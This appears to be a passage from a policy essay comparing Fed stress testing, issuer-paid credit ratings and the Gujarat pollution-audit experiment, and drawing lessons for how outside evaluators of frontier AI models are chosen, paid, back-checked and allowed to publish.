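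Barr also expected comments to push requirements only downward, because banks will object to errors that raise their requirements and ignore the rest. Suppose a model has ten errors that each overstate the fall in capital by 0.1 points and ten that each understate it by the same amount, so the errors cancel out. If the banks get five of the overstatements corrected, then even though each correction was right, the model now understates the fall by 0.5 points.

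The two sides disagree most directly about uncertainty. Banks that can't predict their capital requirement hold extra capital in case it rises. The banks see this extra capital as a cost of arbitrary regulation, while Barr sees it as protection that a more predictable test would remove.

*Written Testimony of Greg Feldberg* (2024), a former Fed analyst's evidence to Congress, separates openness about results from openness about models. Feldberg wanted enough of each to inform banks and markets, but not so much that banks could easily game the test, and he cited OFHEO's disclosure duty as a warning. This distinction seems right. The public needs the scores every year, and banks need a way to challenge errors, but the Fed can meet both needs without revealing every coefficient before the test. An independent panel with access to the models could hear challenges in confidence, and the Fed could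 publish each model after retiring it.

### What the Fed changed

The Fed chose much fuller disclosure. In December 2024 it announced that it would revise the test. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, later regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. A judge paused the case in 2025 while the Fed wrote new rules. On 24 October 2025 the Fed asked for comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025).

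On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised those scenarios and froze banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models that had been through public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. But the freeze did not necessarily favour the banks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Citizens Financial's capital ratio fell by 2.0 points in the 2026 test, compared with 4.0 in 2024, so a new calculation would probably have reduced its buffer.

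The Fed's board approved the final rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against, and announced them the next day. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes them. The Fed will invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the worse result will count, which makes that part of the test stricter. From 2028 the Fed will average the last two results of any bank that took both tests.

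The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, without much effect on their total. Averaging results over two years could halve the swings by itself if results vary independently around a steady level, because the change in a two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago. But averaging also delays changes in a bank's buffer. If the bank's projected fall rises from 3 points to 5, its buffer will at first reflect a fall of only 4.

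The trade groups told the court on 3 December that they were dropping their suit (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry acted deliberately and, on Bowman's account, its action led to a policy change. Whether the change harms the public is disputed. The banks also made their case in open court, where anyone could answer it, which is more respectable than speaking privately to an examiner.

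### When all 32 banks pass

On 24 June 2026 the Federal Reserve announced that all 32 banks in that year's test had stayed above their minimum capital ratio. The scenario included 10% unemployment and a 30% fall in house prices. The banks lost $708 billion in the scenario, yet their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 points, from 12.8% to 11.2%. It would have had to fall about five times as far to reach the 4.5% minimum.

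Bowman said the results showed the strength of the banking system. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributed the results to the scenario's interest rates, which fell less than in the previous test and so left banks with more income. The Fed cited both the smaller fall in rates and higher income from the banks' recent performance, and reported that loan losses rose.

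A clean sweep is not new. All 34 banks cleared the numerical stage in 2017, before the loosening, and all 22 passed in 2025, in a test that Sweet (2025), in *Big banks all pass the Fed’s less vigorous stress tests*, described as notably less vigorous than earlier ones. The number of passes therefore reveals very little. To separate sound banks from an easy test, a regulator could run both the old and the new test on both the old and the new balance sheets. The figures below are invented:

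| Fall in capital ratio | Banks in 2024 | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 test | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 2026 test | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |

The public would normally see only the improvement from 3.0 to 1.6. Safer banks account for little of it, because the same 2026 banks would have lost 2.8 points in the old test. Barr gave a real example of part of this comparison when he said that the loss models the Fed proposed in 2025 would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, with no change in the banks. The Fed expected a new revenue model to offset most of that, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

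Running the stress test on a bank that later failed would show whether the test can detect a known danger. Silicon Valley Bank is the obvious candidate. Feldberg's testimony suggests that the test might have missed its weakness even in a scenario with rising interest rates, because the model would have projected higher interest income for the bank. A simpler international standard, which the United States never adopted, flags a bank if a rate shock would cost it more than 15% of its Tier 1 capital. Silicon Valley Bank estimated in its 2021 accounts that a two-point rise in rates would reduce the economic value of its equity by 35%. The two percentages have different bases, but the gap is wide enough to have prompted questions.

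AI evaluators can make both checks more easily than bank regulators, because a saved model does not change. Whenever they revise a test, they can rerun old models and include one they already know to be dangerous, which would pass only if the test were too easy.

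## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose which credit rating agency would rate each security, paid its fee, and could try another agency if they disliked the rating. Large American banks have no such choice over their stress tests, which the central bank runs.

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower or a bond is to default. Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate the business. S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D for default, and anything rated BBB- or better counts as investment grade.

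### How a mortgage security became AAA

To make a mortgage security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in layers, called tranches. Losses fell on the bottom tranche first, so the top tranche could be far safer than the average loan. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) did the same with bonds, business loans or tranches of other securities.

The bank wanted as much of the pool as possible to be AAA, because investors accept the lowest interest on that part. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, explain how agencies calculated the limit for a CDO. An agency simulated the pool's future many times and found a loss rate so high that the pool had only a tiny chance of exceeding it. One of Fitch's standards put that chance at 0.08% over seven years. The rest of the pool could be AAA:

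AAA share = 1 − extreme loss rate

If the extreme loss rate was 30%, up to 70% of the pool qualified for a AAA rating. On a $1 billion deal, each extra percentage point that qualified let the bank sell another $10 million of debt at that rating.

Agencies gave banks the rating software free, so a bank could estimate the result before asking for a rating. Agencies also sold related advice, such as assessments of a planned deal before the formal rating. The bank and the agency often discussed the assumptions until the deal qualified. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency's rating.

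Investors originally paid for ratings. Becker and Milbourn note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) that the switch to payment by issuers in the early 1970s coincided with cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings. By 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond. The agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating.

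A few clients supplied most of the rating agencies' work. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites a sample from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of securities made from subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), an average of nearly 7% each. In April 2007 an analyst at one agency wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

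Because of regulation, some investors needed a bond to have the right rating even if nobody believed it. In 1975 the SEC created an official category of recognised rating agencies. Rules tied the capital that banks and insurers had to hold to the ratings of their bonds, and some investors could buy only investment-grade bonds.

### Shopping and leniency

In the earlier example, a maker hires three honest evaluators, each with an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe product, and publishes only the best result. An unsafe product then gets a published pass 49% of the time. Now suppose each evaluator also fears losing the client and so passes one in four of the unsafe products it has caught. Out of 100 unsafe products, it misses 20 and catches 80, but passes 20 of those 80 anyway, so its error rate doubles to 40%.

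| Each evaluator's own error | One evaluator | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| 30% (gives way on one in eight) | 30% | 51% | 66% |
| 40% (gives way on one in four) | 40% | 64% | 78% |

Leniency and shopping for a pass need different remedies. Publishing every result would reveal fails that a maker might otherwise hide, but it would not make an evaluator that fears losing the maker's business any stricter.

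In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp modeled how issuers can inflate ratings by shopping among agencies, even when no agency is lenient. Each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer chooses which forecasts to publish. They wanted to explain why ratings became inflated only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s, and their answer was that assets had become more complex. Honest agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by shopping, but they can differ widely about a complicated one.

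For example, if three unbiased forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest is on average about 0.8 points too high. With a standard deviation of ten points, it is about 8.5 points too high. Investors who understood this would discount the published figure, so the model's result also depends on some investors not understanding it.

Bolton and colleagues add leniency. In their model the agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, proposes a rating, and gets its fee only if the issuer buys that rating. Some investors understand the conflict of interest and others take ratings at face value. If an investment defaults after the agency knowingly overrated it, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. An agency that sees a bad investment therefore overrates it if

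fee > accuracy of its information × chance that a bad investment defaults × value of its future business

Suppose a rating agency's fee is $500,000, its information is right 90% of the time, the chance of default is 30%, and its future business is worth $3 million. The expected cost of lying is 0.9 × 0.3 × $3 million, or $810,000, which is more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. In a boom, the chance of default might fall to 10%. The expected cost of lying would then be $270,000, which is less than the fee, so the agency would lie.

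A competitor that halves the agency's future business reduces the expected cost of lying to $405,000, which also makes lying worthwhile unless competition lowers the fee too. Competition in the model therefore has mixed effects on honesty, but it clearly makes ratings shopping easier. Over a wide range of conditions, investors and issuers together do better with one agency than with two. The model probably overstates how well reputation keeps agencies honest, since it assumes that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default.

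### Ratings above the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang tested one of the three big rating agencies for leniency, using data from the agency on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the AAA share that the agency's model allowed with the share that the agency approved.

| CDOs | AAA share under the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | about 63% | about +12 points | about 75% |
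| Fifth with the lowest model share | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest model share | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

The agency adjusted 84% of the deals upward. Agencies had always said that ratings involved judgement as well as modelling, but the manager's experience, insurance and other protections that the model might have missed did not explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009. If the adjustments had been well founded, these deals should have been no riskier than others with the same rating. Griffin and Tang's 2012 article kept these main findings.

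They also found that the agency had not followed its own definition of AAA. Until April 2007, more than 90% of the AAA tranches met only the looser default standard for AA, the next grade down. Using the looser standard added less than three percentage points to the average AAA share. The agency seems to have used it for almost every deal throughout the decade, which looks more like a habit than a favour to particular clients.

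*Rating Shopping or Catering?* examines CDOs rated by Moody's and S&P and finds evidence that rating agencies respond to their competitors. The two agencies often disagreed about the quality of a CDO's assets and how likely those assets were to default together, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other adjusted its own result upward. Investors paid extra for tranches with both ratings, but those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with only one.

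Shopping alone would not produce that last result, because an issuer that can get only one favourable rating should have a worse product than one that can get two. The stricter agency seems to have become more lenient to avoid losing the deal, so the issuer did not have to go elsewhere.

### A third competitor

Before the crisis, many policymakers thought that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds, where Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In real estate, its share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. They could therefore compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in industries where Fitch grew quickly and in those where it grew slowly.

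Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, which used S&P's ratings, firms below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

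Ratings shopping is an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public US corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think Moody's and S&P had less future profit to protect and so put less effort into accuracy. They checked whether Fitch had simply entered industries where default was hard to predict, and found that accounting figures predicted default just as well there as elsewhere.

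Four years later, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This makes the claim that competition inflated corporate ratings doubtful. It bears less directly on the claim that competition made ratings worse at predicting default, and not at all on mortgage securities, where Fitch was already well established.

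Competition has worked better elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that a second agency improved the ratings of insurance companies, and another study showing that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, while a bond may not mature for 20 years.

### Honest error about house prices

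In October 2008 S&P's president, Deven Sharma, gave Congress an innocent explanation for the failures, saying that virtually nobody had foreseen what happened to the housing market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator, which did not depend on fees for each favourable result, had also used a model that badly underestimated defaults.

Honest error must explain much of the overrating. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its default standard. BBB is still investment grade, yet by July 2009 only 37% of the tranches were still rated AAA, and 31% had fallen to CC, close to default. Many ratings would therefore have been far too high even if the agency had followed both.

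But an error about house prices would already be part of the model, so it cannot explain why the agency went beyond the model, or why two agencies with different assumptions so often reached the same answer. Bolton and colleagues also cite research finding that agencies treated large issuers more favourably. Leniency that depends on the client is a sign of capture, although the evidence does not show what individual analysts intended. Sharma pointed out that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers.

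*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the congressionally created Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gave background on the role that rating agencies may have played in the crisis. In the final report of January 2011, the commission's majority called the agencies key enablers of the crisis. That finding covers both bad models and commercial pressure, without separating how much each contributed.

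Requiring several ratings protects against shopping but does little about mistakes that every agency makes, so the balance between the two problems affects the choice of remedy. If 10% of unsafe products fool all three evaluators in the earlier example, and each evaluator independently misses one in nine of the rest, each still has a 20% error rate, but shopping gets an unsafe product through 37% of the time instead of 49%. If the product had to pass all three, it would get through 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the evaluators' errors were fully independent.

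### What the reforms left alone

In 2008 the three agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers of mortgage securities would pay them in advance, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the reason to inflate a rating, but issuers can still hide ratings they dislike, so the remedy also requires agencies to publish every rating an issuer requests. Payment in advance also gives an agency less reason to spend money on careful work, because it gets paid regardless.

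The SEC later barred agencies from rating securities that they had helped to design. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to examine the agencies every year. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign agencies to deals, but the final law only required a study of the idea. The SEC did not create the board, and issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

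*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's ratings tended to be higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Greater regulatory pressure may have weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

### Would paid AI auditors behave differently?

Policy analyst Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that licensed AI auditors would repeat this record if developers could choose and pay them. An auditor would do the least the rules allowed, as quickly and cheaply as possible, because a stricter one would lose clients. Scholl also expects some customers to prefer a lightly audited model, since other people would bear much of the risk. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI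 from killing us all. No pressure* reports a similar warning from Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank.

AI evaluators already face some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the station that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Moody's can rate most corporate bond issuers from their public accounts, but evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. CDO issuers had similar power over rating agencies, because they could stop an agency from publishing a rating by withholding information. Evaluators can at least test a model without permission once it is on sale.

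Concern for reputation did not outweigh rating agencies' conflict of interest when the business in complex securities boomed and any punishment was years away. S&P claimed in 2007 that its reputation mattered more than its revenue, and Moody's chief executive made a similar claim. There was some truth in this, because Becker and Milbourn cite a study of 1997–2002 in which concern for reputation did outweigh the conflict. The usual defence of AI evaluators is similar, that one caught passing a dangerous model would lose its reputation and its licence.

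Losing its reputation can destroy a careless auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had approved. Scholl responds that governments have since avoided closing large accounting firms because so few are left. The big rating agencies also survived. S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims in 2015, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017, less than five months of its 2007 revenue.

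AI evaluators would get some feedback much sooner, since thousands of users look for flaws in a new model within days of its release. That should discourage evaluators from overlooking obvious faults, but the deterrent is weaker for rare disasters. If a wrongly passed model has a 2% chance of causing harm that anyone traces back to the evaluation, concern for its reputation restrains the evaluator only when its future business is worth more than 50 times the fee.

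Licensing has a worse record than reputation as a check on rating agencies. The SEC's official category gave the three agencies a guaranteed market and kept most competitors out, and none of the three lost that status over its mortgage ratings. A regulator that waits for a disaster before withdrawing a licence may find that it cannot do without the firm. Regular back-checks by the licensing body would put more pressure on evaluators, because the checks would detect leniency before anyone was hurt.

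If evaluators were assigned to developers at random, they would not have to fear losing a particular client. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition meant to improve testing methods. That loss seems modest if evaluators are competing to please developers, and an assigning body could give more work to evaluators whose results hold up. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The ratings record cannot show how much stricter either arrangement would make evaluators, because issuers chose and paid the agencies throughout the period when the mortgage ratings failed.

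## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

In 2009 and 2010, the Indian state of Gujarat tried randomly assigning pollution auditors to firms and paying them from a common pool. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, the economists who ran the trial, wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no earlier reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

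### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court created the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. A factory with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

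The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Each four-person audit team needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no report risked closure.

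The low price of audits suggests that these safeguards achieved little. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The board did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to the High Court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board was not following them up, but lost the case.

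### What changed for half the plants

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones as a control group. Forty-two audit firms worked at these plants in the first year and 34 in the second.

Under the new rules, a plant could no longer choose its auditor. The researchers invited every certified audit firm to take part, got more offers than they needed, and assigned firms to plants at random. Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, regardless of its findings. The fee covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.

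Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. The colleges audited only a different, dirtier class of plant, so they did not compete with the audit firms they were checking.

In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor on every pollutant:

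error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The researchers averaged each auditor's errors for water and for air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000. Errors in opposite directions cancel out under this formula, so an auditor who read one pollutant too high and another too low could score as well as a careful one.

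Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the board, so these readings show how auditors behaved under the old rules when they did not expect anyone to check.

### Why readings pile up below a limit

Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant is 100 units, and 100 plants have true readings spread evenly between 50 and 175. Auditors falsify three-quarters of the readings above the limit by reporting each as a number between 75 and 100.

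| Reading | True number of plants | Reported number of plants |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 20 | 20 |
| 75–100 | 20 | 65 |
| 100–125 | 20 | 5 |
| 125–150 | 20 | 5 |
| 150–175 | 20 | 5 |

Nothing in a boiler changes at 100 units, so honest readings should be about as common just above the limit as just below it. A regulator with only the reported numbers would have reason to suspect fraud and could estimate its extent. If the band just below the limit should contain about as many plants as the next band down, roughly 45 of its 65 readings are false.

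Bunching can have innocent explanations, as it could for the European banks that finished just above the 6% pass mark in 2010. A plant that pays to reduce its pollution has little reason to go further than the law requires. A captured regulator might also have set the limit where most plants could just meet it, in which case the readings would be accurate and the limit would be the problem. Back-checks can test both explanations, because under either one the repeat readings would also bunch below the limit.

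In Gujarat, the readings from auditors in the control group did not match the back-checks. The limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit and 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

Back-checkers also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a narrow pass by default than to measure and document a very low reading. If so, some of the cleanest plants got no credit for their low emissions.

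### More honest reports, and less pollution

The comparison below covers all the pollutants. The percentages are approximate, because they come from adding up the article's regression estimates.

| Readings | Control plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |
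| Between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

The new rules therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some bunching remained, so the auditors had not become completely honest.

Several audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was, on average, 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is close to ideal evidence of capture, because the incentives changed while the test and the limit stayed the same.

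About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, with no significant difference between the groups. If the dirtiest plants were the ones that did not file, the reports would understate the problem. The researchers reweighted the data to represent all the plants, and the main effect on false compliance persisted.

About six months after the last audit visit, the four economists measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no report. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, a research centre with which all four economists are affiliated, puts the overall reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but their article gives it only in standard deviations.

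The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties probably explain why. Closure notices and orders to cut off electricity made up less than 10% of its responses to plants at up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to plants above ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to the level at which punishment became likely, which was far above the legal limit.

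The finding about pollution is less secure than the finding about honesty. It depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect roughly in half. The researchers had good reason to keep those readings, because the same plants had records of violations and high results in other samples. They also estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

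### Four changes in one package

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment, random assignment, back-checks or pay for accuracy, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Central payment without random assignment still lets a plant choose a lenient auditor. Back-checks alone are weak if lenient auditors still win business. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples, and a higher fee without monitoring lets the auditor keep the extra money and invent the readings as before.

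Some evidence exists about individual parts of the new rules, though none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. That suggests the bonus mattered, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have caused the jump. Near the end of the trial, auditors in the control group also reported more accurately after a recent back-check of one of their clients. Audit firms that earned more under the new rules remained lenient at their control plants, so higher pay alone did not make them honest.

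The trial therefore does not prove that central payment works. Gujarat adopted a somewhat different arrangement statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL describes this as an expansion of the tested reforms, but does not mention back-checks or accuracy pay in its account of the new scheme and gives no figures for how accurate the audits became.

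India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, points out that a government officer's report overrides the auditor's when they conflict, and that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. This makes an honest auditor less useful, because a polluter can try to influence the officer instead and the public may never see the disagreement. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled payment and rotation of auditors in addition to random assignment.

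### Would it work for frontier models?

The Gujarat auditors were faking data, a cruder problem than the pressures that METR and SecureBio have disclosed, so the 80% reduction is no guide to how much the same rules would improve AI evaluation. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

Repeating a measurement is in some ways easier with AI models than with factories. A saved model stays the same, whereas a factory's emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a back-check. Rerunning an automated test costs little, though laboratory studies and long simulated attacks are expensive. A back-checker can also test a released model without warning, as an ordinary customer. Plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on the day, and a developer that knows when an evaluator is coming could prepare in similar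 ways.

AI evaluations have no known true value to check results against. Two competent chemists who test the same water should get nearly the same answer, but the result of an AI evaluation also depends on elicitation. A back-check should therefore repeat the original test with the same settings, to see whether the evaluator reported honestly, and then make a fresh attempt with different tools, to see whether the evaluator tried hard enough.

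The same difficulty makes it risky to pay evaluators for accuracy. If they earn more for agreeing with the back-checker, an evaluator who discovers a dangerous ability that the back-checker missed would earn less. It would be safer to reward findings that others can reproduce once they know the method.

Back-checks of AI evaluations would also have to cover a larger share of the work than the 20% checked in Gujarat. If a Gujarat team audited 15 plants and falsified one reading at each, the chance that back-checks would cover at least one false reading was 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵), assuming independent draws. For an evaluator that assessed three models a year and falsified one result for each, the chance would be only 49%. Back-checking nearly every major evaluation would address this, and should be affordable because there are so few.

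Random assignment is harder to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with similar skills, whereas the world's few AI evaluators specialise. If only two or three can test a model's biological abilities, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for financial auditors, who face a similar problem, and that seems sensible here too. The back-checkers should still come from an organisation that does not compete for the same work, such as a government institute.

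The biggest difference is that the Gujarat board could punish plants, while voluntary AI evaluation carries no such penalties. In the year before the trial, the board cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had utilities cut off at about 10%. Changing who pays might still make AI evaluation reports more honest, since honesty depends on the evaluator's incentives. But the Gujarat plants reduced their pollution where they had most to fear from an honest report, so there is little reason to expect developers to respond the same way without penalties.

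Bunching would be a useful warning sign in AI evaluations, but detecting it takes many results. The Gujarat experiment had hundreds of readings on a numerical scale, with limits that the plants had not written. A handful of AI developers with thresholds like "meaningful help" do not produce comparable data. Where thresholds are numerical, an outside body could express each score as a percentage of its threshold and pool results from many tests and developers over several years. It would also need the failed and unpublished results, because a developer that published only its passes would create a sharp drop at the threshold even if every score were honest.

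## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike Gujarat's factories, which a court required to admit auditors, Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators voluntarily, after their chief executives promised in September 2026 to do so.

In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

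According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Under the two companies' promises, an outside evaluator would have roughly the same view as an employee but could publish information that employees must keep confidential. Amodei did not include stopping a release in his list of evaluators' duties.

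### The agreements side by side

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

The comparison below covers three of these arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the Anthropic terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes most of Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's.

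| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six staff for four months; code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
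| Payment | None | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Choice of staff | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
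| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with a restriction on what employees tell Apollo | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Escalation | METR can dispute redactions in public | OpenAI's dispute process; Apollo can publish the limits on its work | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board's safety committee |

### The argument over publication

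The companies had privately asked for more control than these terms give them. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would have protected secrets but made each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

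By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. The company told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It also said it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which confirms part of the two people's account. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

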